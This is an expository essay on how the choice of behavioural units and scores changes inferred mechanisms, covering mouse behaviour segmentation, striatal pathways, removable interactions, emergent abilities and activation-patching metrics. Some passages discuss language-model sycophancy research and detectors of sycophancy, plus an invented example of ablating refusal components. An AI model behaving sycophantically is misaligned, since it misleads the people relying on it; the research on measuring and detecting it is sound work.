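Each syllable has its own $A$, $B$ and $c$, and therefore its own rule for how one posture leads to the next. The rule for rearing might move the body upwards, while the rule for pausing would keep it still. The algorithm estimates the rules, the syllable in each frame and the probability that one syllable follows another, without labelled examples.

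The user doesn't tell MoSeq which behaviours exist, but does influence how long they last. A setting called *stickiness* makes the model more or less inclined to stay in the same state. If the probability of staying from one frame to the next is $p$, the average visit lasts

$$\frac{1}{1-p} \text{ frames}.$$

At 30 frames per second, a behaviour with a probability of 1/2 of continuing into the next frame lasts 67 ms on average, and one with a probability of 11/12 lasts 400 ms. The durations inferred from a recording can differ from these averages, but Berman objects that the model still assumes a single timescale. Real behaviours range from reflexes lasting tens of milliseconds to a night's sleep.

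MoSeq originally required depth cameras, but most laboratories use ordinary video and software that tracks *keypoints*, such as the ears and the base of the tail. In *Keypoint-MoSeq*, Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024) applied the original method to keypoints and got implausibly short syllables. The tracked points jittered even when a mouse was immobile, and MoSeq classified the jitter as changes in behaviour. When several cameras filmed the same body part, its overall path was the same in each recording but the jitter was different, which confirmed that the jitter was a tracking error.

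Smoothing the data removed the jitter but also blurred the real transitions. Weinreb and colleagues therefore built a new version, keypoint-MoSeq, which estimates the error in each keypoint together with the animal's posture and syllable. If one point jumps implausibly while the others stay still, the model can attribute the jump to error and keep the same syllable.

### Comparing MoSeq with clustering methods

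MotionMapper, B-SOiD and VAME instead describe the movement around each frame by a set of features and then group frames with similar features. MotionMapper measures how strongly each part of the posture oscillates at a range of frequencies, and places similar movements close together on a map. VAME uses a neural network to summarise a sliding window of postures. The grouping usually does not favour keeping consecutive frames in the same group, so small changes in the features can switch the assigned label back and forth between groups.

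Weinreb and colleagues ran all four methods on the same keypoint recordings of mice. The median unit lasted about 400 ms with keypoint-MoSeq and between 33 and 100 ms with the other three. During a single rear, keypoint-MoSeq typically found two transitions, one into the rear and one out of it, while B-SOiD found five to ten. Changing the other methods' settings over a wide range did not remove the difference.

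The 400 ms figure is weak evidence by itself, because users set the stickiness to match the timescale on which they see sudden changes in mouse movement. A head-mounted sensor provided a better test. Its readings of acceleration and orientation tended to change suddenly at keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries, but changed less or not at all at the other methods' boundaries. The height of a rearing mouse tended to peak at B-SOiD's boundaries, which could make a neuron that tracks height look like one that starts an act.

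The methods also differed in how their units lined up with changes in dopamine, a chemical signal that Weinreb and colleagues measured in the dorsolateral striatum, an area involved in selecting actions. Dopamine usually rose at the start of a keypoint-MoSeq syllable. At the start of the other methods' units, it was usually flat, having just reached a high or low point. When the researchers realigned the dopamine signal to random moments within each unit, the average pattern changed for keypoint-MoSeq but changed little for the other methods, so their start times were often no more informative than random times during the same behaviour.

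All four methods nevertheless found units with consistently high or low dopamine and captured coarse features of movement equally well. Any of them could have shown which behaviours go with high dopamine. However, a researcher asking whether dopamine rises when a mouse begins a new behaviour would have concluded that it does using keypoint-MoSeq, and probably that it doesn't using any of the other three.

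Weinreb and colleagues, who developed keypoint-MoSeq, made this comparison, and some of their tests favoured their own method. They had already used depth-based MoSeq to discover that dopamine changes at syllable boundaries, so a method that reproduced those boundaries was likely to reproduce the dopamine result. The tests against the head sensor and human labels are more independent, although keypoint-MoSeq's overall advantage in matching human labels was modest. Earlier researchers, including VAME's developers, had found that MoSeq did worse than its rivals on keypoints, and Weinreb and colleagues confirmed this and then corrected it. A comparison by people with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing than either side's.

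The best method also depends on what the units are for. In *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes*, Miller, Luxem and colleagues (2024) used VAME to compare normal mice with mice carrying a mutation linked to Alzheimer's disease. They tried two ways of grouping postures and chose the one that predicted a mouse's genotype more accurately (93.8% versus 90.6%). This is a sensible criterion for detecting disease, but units that distinguish two groups of mice need not begin and end where the brain switches between actions.

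### Two pathways in the striatum

The choice of timescale also affects an old dispute about the striatum, which sends signals through two sets of neurons, the direct and indirect pathways. In the traditional account, the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it. McKinley, McCarthy and Lynch (2013), in *In vivo Photometry during Movement Changes Our Understanding of the Direct and Indirect Pathways*, compare them to a car's accelerator and brake. Stimulation experiments support this account, since activating the direct pathway can start locomotion and activating the indirect pathway can stop it.

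Cui, Jun and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent activation of striatal direct and indirect pathways during action initiation*, measured activity in each pathway through an optical fibre while mice performed a task for a reward. Activity in both pathways rose when the mice began an action, but not when they were inactive. Both pathways in one hemisphere also became active before movements towards the opposite side. These recordings suggested that the indirect pathway was not simply a brake, since a brake should not become more active just as the mouse starts to move.

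One explanation is that the direct pathway selects the desired action while the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors. Li and Jin (2023) call this the "Co-activation" model in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection*. Under this model, both pathways would be active at the start of any action. To distinguish it from simple cooperation, researchers need to know which actions accompany each pathway's activity and exactly when that activity occurs.

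Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2018), in *The Striatum Organizes 3D Behavior via Moment-to-Moment Action Selection*, used MoSeq to divide spontaneous behaviour into 41 common syllables with a median length of 347 ms. They recorded the direct and indirect pathways simultaneously in the same mice, using indicators of two colours. When they averaged activity over seconds to minutes, it rose with the mouse's speed in both pathways. Both correlations weakened over shorter periods. At the timescale of individual syllables, direct-pathway activity rose with three-dimensional speed, while indirect-pathway activity fell.

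The average activity of the two pathways was still correlated across syllables (0.76). The pathways differed mainly within syllables. During part of a running syllable, for instance, direct-pathway activity was high while indirect-pathway activity was suppressed.

A simple model illustrates how the same recording could support both cooperation and opposition. Suppose that the two pathways share a slow signal $S$ and receive a fast signal $F$ with opposite signs:

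$$\text{direct} = S + F, \qquad \text{indirect} = S - F.$$

If $S$ and $F$ are unrelated, the correlation between the pathways is

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(S) - \operatorname{var}(F)}{\operatorname{var}(S) + \operatorname{var}(F)}.$$

When the two signals have equal variance, the correlation is zero. Averaging over a period that contains ten independent fast fluctuations leaves $S$ almost unchanged but divides the variance of $F$ by ten, which raises the correlation to about 0.82. Someone who saw only the longer averages would conclude that the pathways do nearly the same thing.

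Markowitz and colleagues also used syllables to identify which pathway individual neurons belonged to. A classifier using a neuron's pattern of activity across syllables identified its pathway 85–100% of the time when the researchers had recorded the pathways in separate mice. Classifiers that used simple measures such as speed and height did significantly worse. Performance fell when the researchers recorded both kinds of neuron in the same mice, though they had only 92 such neurons.

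In a lesion experiment, mice with damage to the dorsolateral striatum moved at similar speeds to controls and showed no obvious change in behaviour on video. They also performed much the same syllables, but in a more random order. A researcher who measured only speed would have concluded that the damage had little effect, and would have missed the region's role in assembling behaviour. This evidence also comes from MoSeq's developers, one of whom, Sandeep Robert Datta, founded the company Syllable Life Sciences and is named on a patent related to the method.

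### Later accounts of the pathways

In *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons support behavior encoding*, Varin, Cornil and colleagues (2023) used longer, more familiar categories. An algorithm grouped postures, and the researchers then assigned each group to one of 12 behaviours, such as grooming or walking straight ahead. They imaged individual neurons for 30 minutes while mice explored a box.

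For most behaviours, the same direct-pathway neurons became active each time, while activity in the indirect pathway was less consistent. Indirect neurons were most informative through which of them fell silent. Varin and colleagues could identify behaviours equally well from either pathway, so the pathways seemed to carry similar amounts of information in different forms. They propose that direct neurons promote several behaviours available in a situation, while indirect neurons suppress all but the one the animal performs, and that the indirect neurons that would suppress that behaviour stay silent.

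Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues reach a different conclusion about those neurons in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*. In their model, the difference between activity in the direct and indirect pathways selects an action, and the sum of the two controls learning afterwards. The neurons that would suppress the action should therefore be quiet before it starts. Once it has started, they should become active together with the neurons that promote it, so that the brain can adjust the right connections if the outcome is bad.

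Lindsey and colleagues tested this prediction on Markowitz and colleagues' recordings. Just before a syllable began, the direct neurons that responded during it tended to be more active than usual, and the corresponding indirect neurons less active. Activity then rose in both. The same pattern appeared in four mice in which the researchers had recorded both kinds of neuron together.

This test depends heavily on accurate boundaries. If the start times were wrong by a few hundred milliseconds in either direction, the average would mix activity from before and after the start. The model's two stages could then look like ordinary joint activity.

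Differences in segmentation cannot explain the whole dispute, however. Li and Jin trained mice to press one of two levers depending on how long they had waited, so each choice was a clearly defined event. Briefly inhibiting the indirect pathway with light improved the mice's choices, but destroying the pathway's neurons worsened them. The behavioural unit was the same in both experiments, so it cannot explain the opposite results. Li and Jin explain them with a model in which the indirect pathway contains two interacting subcircuits with opposite effects on the output.

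### Separating segmentation from recording method

The studies of the two pathways differ in much more than how they divide behaviour:

| Study | Recording | Unit of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Combined signal from many neurons, with each pathway in separate mice | Actions in a reward task |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Combined signal from both pathways in the same mice, and individual neurons, mostly in separate mice | Syllables of about a third of a second |
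| Varin and colleagues | Individual neurons, with each pathway in separate mice | 12 labelled behaviours |

A signal combined across neurons can hide differences between them. If one group of indirect-pathway neurons becomes active as another falls silent, the total may barely change. When researchers record each pathway in a different mouse, they can compare the pathways only by assuming that both animals performed the same act in the same way.

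The recordings are also slow. All three studies used calcium indicators, proteins whose fluorescence changes when neurons are active. Markowitz and colleagues found that their combined signal lagged behind electrical activity by about 300 ms, nearly the length of a median syllable, so the signal at the start of one syllable would mostly reflect the one before. They therefore timed changes in activity using the signal's rate of change, which lagged by only about 10 ms. *Cortical and striatal circuits together encode transitions in natural behavior*, which examines neuronal firing during grooming, gives slower calcium signals as a reason its timings are hard to compare with theirs.

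The length of a recording can also affect the result. Varin and colleagues found that the similarity between two behaviours predicted the similarity of their neural activity better in the direct pathway than in the indirect one. An earlier study had found no such difference. When Varin and colleagues analysed only the first 10 minutes or less of their recordings, the difference disappeared, even though they divided behaviour in the same way.

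The clearest evidence about segmentation therefore comes from comparisons within a single set of recordings. Weinreb and colleagues changed the boundaries while keeping the dopamine signal the same, and Markowitz and colleagues changed the averaging period. Both changes altered the apparent relation between brain and behaviour. Comparing Cui and colleagues' results with those of Varin and colleagues does not support as firm a conclusion.

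### Natural joints and timescales

If behaviour has natural boundaries, one way of dividing it into units should be better than the others. *Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior*, an introduction to MoSeq, argues that because the method finds behavioural modules, or syllables, lasting less than a second, the brain probably contains neural correlates of the syllables, of the rules that order them, or of both. This inference from behavioural categories to mechanisms needs further evidence, because a foot striking the floor can suddenly change an animal's acceleration without any matching switch in the brain.

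Some evidence suggests that the boundaries are more than products of the algorithm. When Weinreb and colleagues gave keypoint-MoSeq artificial data with no division into blocks, it failed to find distinct syllables. Syllables from two-dimensional and three-dimensional tracking of the same mice also had transitions at similar times. Experimenters have also made individual syllables more frequent by triggering dopamine release whenever a mouse performed them. This shows that the brain can single out a syllable for learning, but it might also do this for many other movements that an algorithm can detect.

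The number of syllable categories is less stable than the timing of their boundaries. Three-dimensional tracking split a turning syllable found with two-dimensional tracking into three, which differed in head position, and split a rearing syllable into six. So even when an algorithm finds the boundaries between movements, which movements it groups together can depend on the camera.

The boundaries between units also change with the timescale. When Weinreb and colleagues set keypoint-MoSeq to a short timescale, it divided a fly's fast walking into six phases of the stride. At longer timescales, these merged into two units, matching the alternating movements of two sets of legs, and then into one, although the fly's movement was the same. A neuron that fired whenever certain legs swung forward would look specialised for particular units at the short timescale, but at the longest it might seem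 to fire steadily during "walking". Mice also move on more than one timescale, making fast head movements in time with their breathing as well as slower syllables.

Neural activity can follow a learned sequence of movements as a single unit. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors in the striatal direct and indirect pathways* describes mice that learned to press a lever four times at increasing speed. With training, some striatal neurons came to mark the beginning or end of the sequence instead of each press. Both pathways contained such neurons, but during the sequence some direct-pathway neurons stayed active while some indirect-pathway neurons were inhibited. *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* also reports that the pathways are active together at the start of a sequence and that their activity is largely separate during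 it. Averaging over all four presses would mix these two patterns.

In Berman's view, the choice between discrete and continuous descriptions depends on the question. Researchers can describe most movement of the roundworm *C. elegans* by the position of a wave travelling along its body. Forward crawling, backward crawling and two kinds of pause emerge from the equations for that wave, so researchers don't have to impose these categories. They cannot yet derive categories so directly for animals with legs. Fruit flies also spend about half their time on movements that don't belong to any common, repeated pattern, and a method that assigns every frame to a unit has to assign those movements to units too.

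These results fit a hierarchy of timescales better than a single correct list of units. Keypoint-MoSeq cannot represent such a hierarchy, because each run uses one timescale and does not model how short units nest inside longer ones. Miller and colleagues partly addressed this by combining their 30 short motifs into 11 larger "communities", based on which motifs tended to follow one another. Other researchers look for behavioural states in neural data alone, so they don't have to choose behavioural boundaries first, but they must choose a timescale for the neural activity.

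### Tokens, sentences and whole responses

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Its output therefore has exact boundaries at the finest scale, but researchers must still decide how many tokens make up a behaviour. The log-probability that a model gives a response $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

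$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Many circuit studies score a single token, such as the last two digits of a year in Greater-Than or the model's next prediction in Makou and colleagues' 2026 experiments on copying. Sycophancy and refusal usually span whole sentences or replies, and a component that matters for a reply may have little effect on any particular token.

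Averaging over a reply can also hide a component that matters at one point. Suppose a 100-token reply depends on the "not" in "that is not correct". Ablating component A lowers the log-probability of "not" by 2 and affects nothing else. Ablating component B, which helps with grammar, lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05. A's average effect over the reply is 0.02 and B's is 0.05, so a search based on the average would rank B higher, while a search that scored only "not" would rank A far above B.

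Scoring only the beginning of a reply has the opposite weakness. In an invented example, a model opens 80% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. It withholds the harmful content 90% of the time after a refusal and 10% of the time after any other opening. Ablating component C halves the number of replies that open with a refusal. Ablating component D does not change how replies open, but it lowers the rate at which the model withholds the content after a refusal from 90% to 50%.

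| | Opens with a refusal | Withholds the harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 80% | 74% |
| C ablated | 40% | 42% |
| D ablated | 80% | 42% |

A researcher who scored only the first few tokens would detect the effect of C and miss that of D. One who scored only the reply as a whole would find that both matter but could not tell their effects apart. Scoring the opening and the rest separately shows that C affects how the model begins and D affects whether it continues that way.

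Published results on sycophancy also depend on the unit. In the long conversations that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested in 2025, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement differ greatly when judged by the turn at which the model first gave in, but look much more alike when judged by how often it changed position over the whole conversation.

It also matters where in the text researchers read a model's activity. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found activity related to harmfulness and refusal at different places in the input, so moving the reference point changed which category the activity seemed to represent. Aligning a neural recording poses a similar problem.

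A full stop need not mark a change in what the model is computing, even though sentences may seem a natural compromise between tokens and whole replies. Researchers could test this the way Weinreb and colleagues tested their syllables, by comparing average activity aligned to the starts of sentences with average activity aligned to random tokens inside them. If the averages looked the same, sentence boundaries would be no better than arbitrary points for locating changes in the computation.

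## How the choice of score changes the inferred mechanism

Two researchers can agree on which replies count as refusals, and on where each reply starts and ends, but score refusal differently. One might record how often a model refuses, and the other the log-probability it gives to a refusal. The two scores usually rise and fall together, but researchers infer mechanisms largely from comparisons of size, such as which of two lesions did more damage, or whether an ability grew slowly or appeared suddenly. These comparisons can change with the score even when both scores put every case in the same order.

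### Interactions that depend on the scale

The *log-odds* of an event with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so an even chance has log-odds of 0. Suppose a hint always adds 1 to the log-odds that a person will recall a word, however long they have studied it.

| Study time | Log-odds without and with the hint | Probability without and with the hint | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.73 | 0.23 |
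| Long | 2 and 3 | 0.88 and 0.95 | 0.07 |

The hint helps equally after short and long study sessions when its effect is measured in log-odds, but three times as much after the short session when measured in probability. Psychologists call the second result an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. The interaction here comes entirely from the scale, but psychologists might explain it by supposing that hints and study act on the same mental process.

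The choice of score also affects what researchers infer from ablations. If removing a component lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every task, accuracy falls by 23 percentage points on a task where the model was right 73% of the time, and by 7 points on a task where it was right 95% of the time. A researcher who scored accuracy could report that the component was specialised for the harder task.

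In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) worked out when such conclusions are safe. In his example, people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and their scores fall further in one condition than the other. Researchers would typically conclude that forgetting is faster in that condition. Loftus drew four curves that might relate the quality of a stored memory to the probability of a correct answer. On two of them the conclusion held. On another, forgetting was equally fast in both conditions, and on the last it was faster in the condition with the smaller drop. All four curves rose steadily, so the recall scores were no basis for choosing between them.

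Later writers call an interaction *removable* if some transformation that preserves the order of the scores removes it. A crossover interaction is not removable. If the hint raised scores after short study and lowered them after long study, any such transformation would leave the first change positive and the second negative, so the two could never be equal. These transformations don't affect the result of a state-trace analysis either, because it also depends only on the order of the scores.

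Larger experiments can reveal interactions that survive rescaling even when nothing crosses over. Loftus gives these scores for two factors with three levels each:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **q** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **p** | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom. If some rescaling removed the interaction, each rescaled score would be the sum of a row value and a column value. Since 0.70 is greater than 0.65, $r + b > q + c$. Since 0.45 is greater than 0.35, $q + a > p + b$. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $r + a > p + c$, but the score for r and a (0.50) is lower than the score for p and c (0.55). Therefore, no rescaling can remove the interaction.

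Response times have the same difficulty as probabilities. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use the diffusion model, in which a person deciding whether some letters form a word gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The average response time is

$$T = T_{er} + \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{2s^2}\right),$$

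where $v$ is the *drift rate* (the quality of the evidence), $a$ is the distance between the boundaries, $s$ is the noise, and $T_{er}$ is the time taken to see the letters and press a button. With $T_{er} = 300$ ms, $a = 0.14$ and $s = 0.1$, lowering the drift rate from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 34 ms, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 113 ms. Suppose that blurring the letters reduces everyone's drift rate by 0.1, and that older people start at 0.2 and younger people at 0.5. A researcher who compared milliseconds would conclude that blurring harms older people's processing more than three times as much.

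The example is deliberately simple. Wagenmakers and colleagues note that in real data, ageing mostly lengthens $T_{er}$ and widens the boundaries. Few psychologists seem to know about the problem. When Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 students and academics a removable interaction, only four recognised it as one. They also judged that only four of 66 interactions published in a year of *Psychology and Aging* clearly could not be removed.

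### Findings that replicated for decades

Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the score misleads in the same direction each time. Rotello, Heit and Dubé made this argument in 2015, using well-known findings that many laboratories had reproduced. One concerned police lineups. The witness sees all the faces together in a *simultaneous* lineup and one at a time in a *sequential* lineup.

Researchers had usually scored lineups by the *diagnosticity ratio*, the rate at which witnesses identify the culprit divided by the rate at which they identify an innocent suspect. In a meta-analysis of 72 tests with more than 13,000 participants, the ratio was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. Many researchers recommended the sequential procedure, and about 30% of US jurisdictions adopted some form of it.

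The ratio rises when witnesses become more cautious, even if their memory stays the same. For example, suppose a witness judges a single face and says "yes" whenever its familiarity exceeds a threshold. Familiarity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for innocent people and 2 for culprits.

| Threshold | Culprits identified | Innocent people identified | Ratio | Difference |
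|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 10 | 0.62 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 22 | 0.48 |

The witness's ability to tell culprits from innocent people is the same in every row. Signal detection theory measures this ability by $d'$, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and $d'$ is always 2. Yet as the threshold rises, memory appears to improve if judged by the ratio and to get worse if judged by the difference.

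Researchers can check which score suits their data by asking witnesses how confident they are and plotting correct identifications against false ones at each level of confidence. This plot is called a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC. The points for equally accurate witnesses would lie on a straight line through the origin if the ratio measured only accuracy, or on a straight line with a slope of 1 if the difference did. In practice the points lie on a curve, roughly as signal detection theory predicts.

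Using the difference also misled psychologists who study reasoning. In a typical experiment, people accept about 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. The difference between their acceptance of valid and invalid arguments is also larger when the conclusion is unbelievable. For about thirty years, psychologists took this to show that people reason more accurately about unbelievable conclusions, and built theories of the mental processes responsible. When Dube, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings in 2010, the ROCs were curved, and a change in people's willingness to say "valid" was enough to explain the results, so the gain in accuracy probably did not exist. Rotello and Heit later raised the same objection to brain-imaging studies of reasoning, in which a comparison meant to isolate accuracy had isolated this willingness instead.

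The lineup debate also shows that a better score may itself need correcting. Early ROC studies tended to favour simultaneous lineups. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the area under an ROC depends on the structure of the task as well as on memory. A witness who always picks someone from a fair six-person lineup will choose an innocent suspect only one time in six, so the lineup's curve stops at a false identification rate of 1/6, while the curve for a single face continues to 1. Kaesler and colleagues instead fitted a separate model of each procedure to older studies, a new experiment and eight recent studies. Witnesses were more cautious in sequential lineups, but the strength of their memory differed little or not at all between the procedures.

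Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reach a different result. In a laboratory study with 6,230 participants, the fitted $d'$ was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. A smaller field study with the Houston police gave 2.93 and 2.03, but nobody knew which suspects were guilty, so the model had to estimate that too. Witnesses in both studies saw every face, whereas Kaesler and colleagues modelled a procedure that ends at the first "yes", so both findings may be correct. Wixted and Mickes also proposed the theory that predicts an advantage for simultaneous lineups. The old case for sequential lineups looks weak on any of these measures, but the size of the difference in memory depends on the model and the procedure.

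### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers also infer mechanisms from how test scores change as language models get larger, but an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a jump. If the score stays near zero and then jumps, researchers might infer that a new circuit formed at that size, even if the models improved steadily. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and counts as correct only if every one is right. If each token is right with probability $q$ and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $q^{50}$. As $q$ rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then 0.99, the share of correct answers rises from 0.5% to 7.7% and then 60.5%. Real errors tend to cluster, because one mistake leads to others, so the actual jump may be less steep.

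Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps arose in this way. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement became much smoother. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict score.

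Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the idea of emergent abilities, replied that people often want an exact answer, and that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. This is a good reason to judge a model's usefulness by exact scoring, but it doesn't turn a jump in that score into evidence of a new mechanism.

Du and colleagues replied more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by how well they predicted text during training instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the prediction error fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. So the choice of score explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

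Researchers have also linked a sudden change to particular components in at least one case. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that attention heads which continue repeated sequences form within a short period early in training, at the same time as a visible bump in the model's prediction error, a continuous score. A smooth curve doesn't establish that a mechanism developed gradually, because a model's average score would still rise smoothly if it learned hundreds of skills abruptly but at different times. To find out whether a circuit formed suddenly, researchers have to examine the components at successive points in training.

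### Which components a patching score can miss

The choice of score also affects which parts of a network researchers find. In the form of activation patching that Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, a researcher runs the model on an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", restores one component's activity from the ordinary prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and measures how far the output moves back towards "Paris". Writing $o$, $a$ and $r$ for the ordinary, altered and restored runs, the three common scores are:

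- *Probability*, the change in the probability of the right answer: $P_r(\text{Paris}) - P_a(\text{Paris})$.
- *Logit difference*, the change in $\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 1 means full recovery.
- *KL divergence*, the reduction in distance from the ordinary run's whole distribution: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_o \,\|\, P_a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_o \,\|\, P_r)$.

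The logit difference equals $\ln\frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Rome})}$, so it relates to probability much as log-odds do in the example of the hint.

Zhang and Nanda tested the scores in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. The circuit Wang and colleagues had earlier traced for this task includes two attention heads that lower the score of the right name. Restoring such a head should make the right answer less likely. But the right answer's probability in the altered runs averaged only 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant about −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so they did not detect it using probability.

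Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the probability of the original answer to about 0.0005. This left little room for it to fall further, so the probability score missed both heads that hurt performance on the task. The logit difference has no lower limit and detected them. A researcher who used probability alone might have concluded that every important head in the circuit helps with the task.

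The logit difference, by contrast, misses changes that scale the probabilities of both names by the same factor. Suppose that ablating a head changes the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.06 and 0.01. The logit difference stays the same, although the model now gives 93% of its probability to other words. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, because a head that favours all names equally should not count as part of a circuit for choosing between two names. They are right if the behaviour being explained is choosing between Mary and John, but if it is completing the sentence correctly, the head belongs in the circuit and the logit difference does not detect it.

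KL divergence would register that change because it includes every word, but it would also register changes unrelated to names. It can miss effects on unlikely words, because it weights each word by its probability in the ordinary run. If the probability of "John" fell from 0.001 to 0.0001 and words other than "Mary" gained the lost probability, the divergence would be only about 0.001, while the logit difference would change by 2.3.

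In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, the score affected where factual knowledge seemed to be. Meng and colleagues had proposed that such models retrieve a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject, for example the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLP layers at that token with the effect at the subject's middle tokens:

| How the researchers altered the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
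|---|---|---|
| Swapped in another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token seems to matter far more than the middle ones when the score is probability and the subject is swapped, but less so when the score is the logit difference and noise is used instead. The probability scale may explain part of this discrepancy. If an answer starts at log-odds of −4, raising them by 1 adds 0.03 to its probability and raising them by 3 adds 0.25, so an effect three times as large looks more than eight times as large. Probability can therefore make a moderately uneven pattern look sharply localised.

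Besides the score, the choice of which names to alter affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the repeated name, patching found at most one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they altered the earlier names instead, almost every combination of methods found all three.

### Scoring whole circuits

Similar choices arise when researchers test a finished circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that apparently minor details of the ablation greatly changed faithfulness scores, including whether they tested components or individual connections. They concluded that the ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. For example, if the replacement activity comes from sentences with other names, the circuit only has to supply what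 differs between those sentences and the originals. If the researcher sets the activity to zero, the circuit also has to supply everything the sentences have in common, such as their grammar.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, around a related ambiguity. A researcher might want the parts of a network that help it to do a task, or the parts that make it behave as it does, mistakes included. They therefore score a search method in two ways. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the connections. The scores are

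$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

A high CPR means the circuits perform well, and a low CMD means they match the full model closely. Heads that lower the score of the right name would reduce CPR, so a method tuned for CPR should discard them, while one tuned for CMD should keep them because the full model contains them. When a circuit scores above 1, as one of Rai and colleagues' circuits did with 1.22, the excess improves CPR but worsens CMD.

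The form of a detector's answers can change a comparison as much as the scoring formula. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) compared a probe of a small network's internal activity with a large language model acting as judge. Both were used to detect sycophancy and two other traits in 720 replies, and both were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When the task was to recognise replies to prompts that encouraged a trait, the probe scored 0.804 and the judge, which could answer only yes or no, scored 0.718. When Shin asked the judge a more specific question and recorded its confidence, it scored 0.834, and the difference between probe and judge was no longer statistically reliable.

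The result also depended on what counted as positive. Only 61% of the replies to those prompts displayed the trait. When Shin counted only these replies as positive, the judge led by 0.811 to 0.690 even with yes-or-no answers. That lead is less certain, because another automatic judge supplied the labels and the two judges may share errors. Still, a researcher who saw only the yes-or-no results for prompts might have concluded that internal activity contains information about the prompts that the text of the replies does not, when much of the gap came from restricting the judge to yes-or-no answers.

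### Grounds for preferring a score

Loftus's answer was that a response probability is interesting only for what it reflects about some part of a theory. Researchers therefore need to specify how that part affects the score. Signal detection theory does this for memory tests, and researchers can check it against the shape of an ROC. The basis for such a link is unusually strong in neural networks, because their equations are known exactly. In a standard language model, the last layer converts the sum of all the components' outputs into logits, so apart from a final rescaling step, their direct contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. This is a reason to use the logit difference when comparing direct effects. The argument is weaker for effects that pass through later components, because they may not add up on any simple scale.

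No one knows the corresponding equations for a brain, and fitting a model doesn't remove the problem. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* points out that even an interaction between fitted drift rates can be removable, so the conclusion depends on whether there is a reason to prefer the drift-rate scale. The problem also arises in models whose parameters are probabilities. *Testing Interactions in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* recommends comparing such parameters by ratios, because differences can create an artificial interaction. If ageing halved the chance of storing a word, from 0.8 to 0.4 in one condition and from 0.4 to 0.2 in another, the differences would be unequal although the proportional loss was the same.

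When no theory favours one score, researchers can try several. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control*, a study of memory for sounds, did this for two removable interactions. The results agreed across accuracy, response time and a combination of the two, and also when the researchers replaced median response times with means, trimmed means or logarithms. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the scores could easily have given different results. Accuracy is therefore a more demanding check than a logarithm, which is almost a straight line over a narrow range of response times and so is unlikely to change the result.

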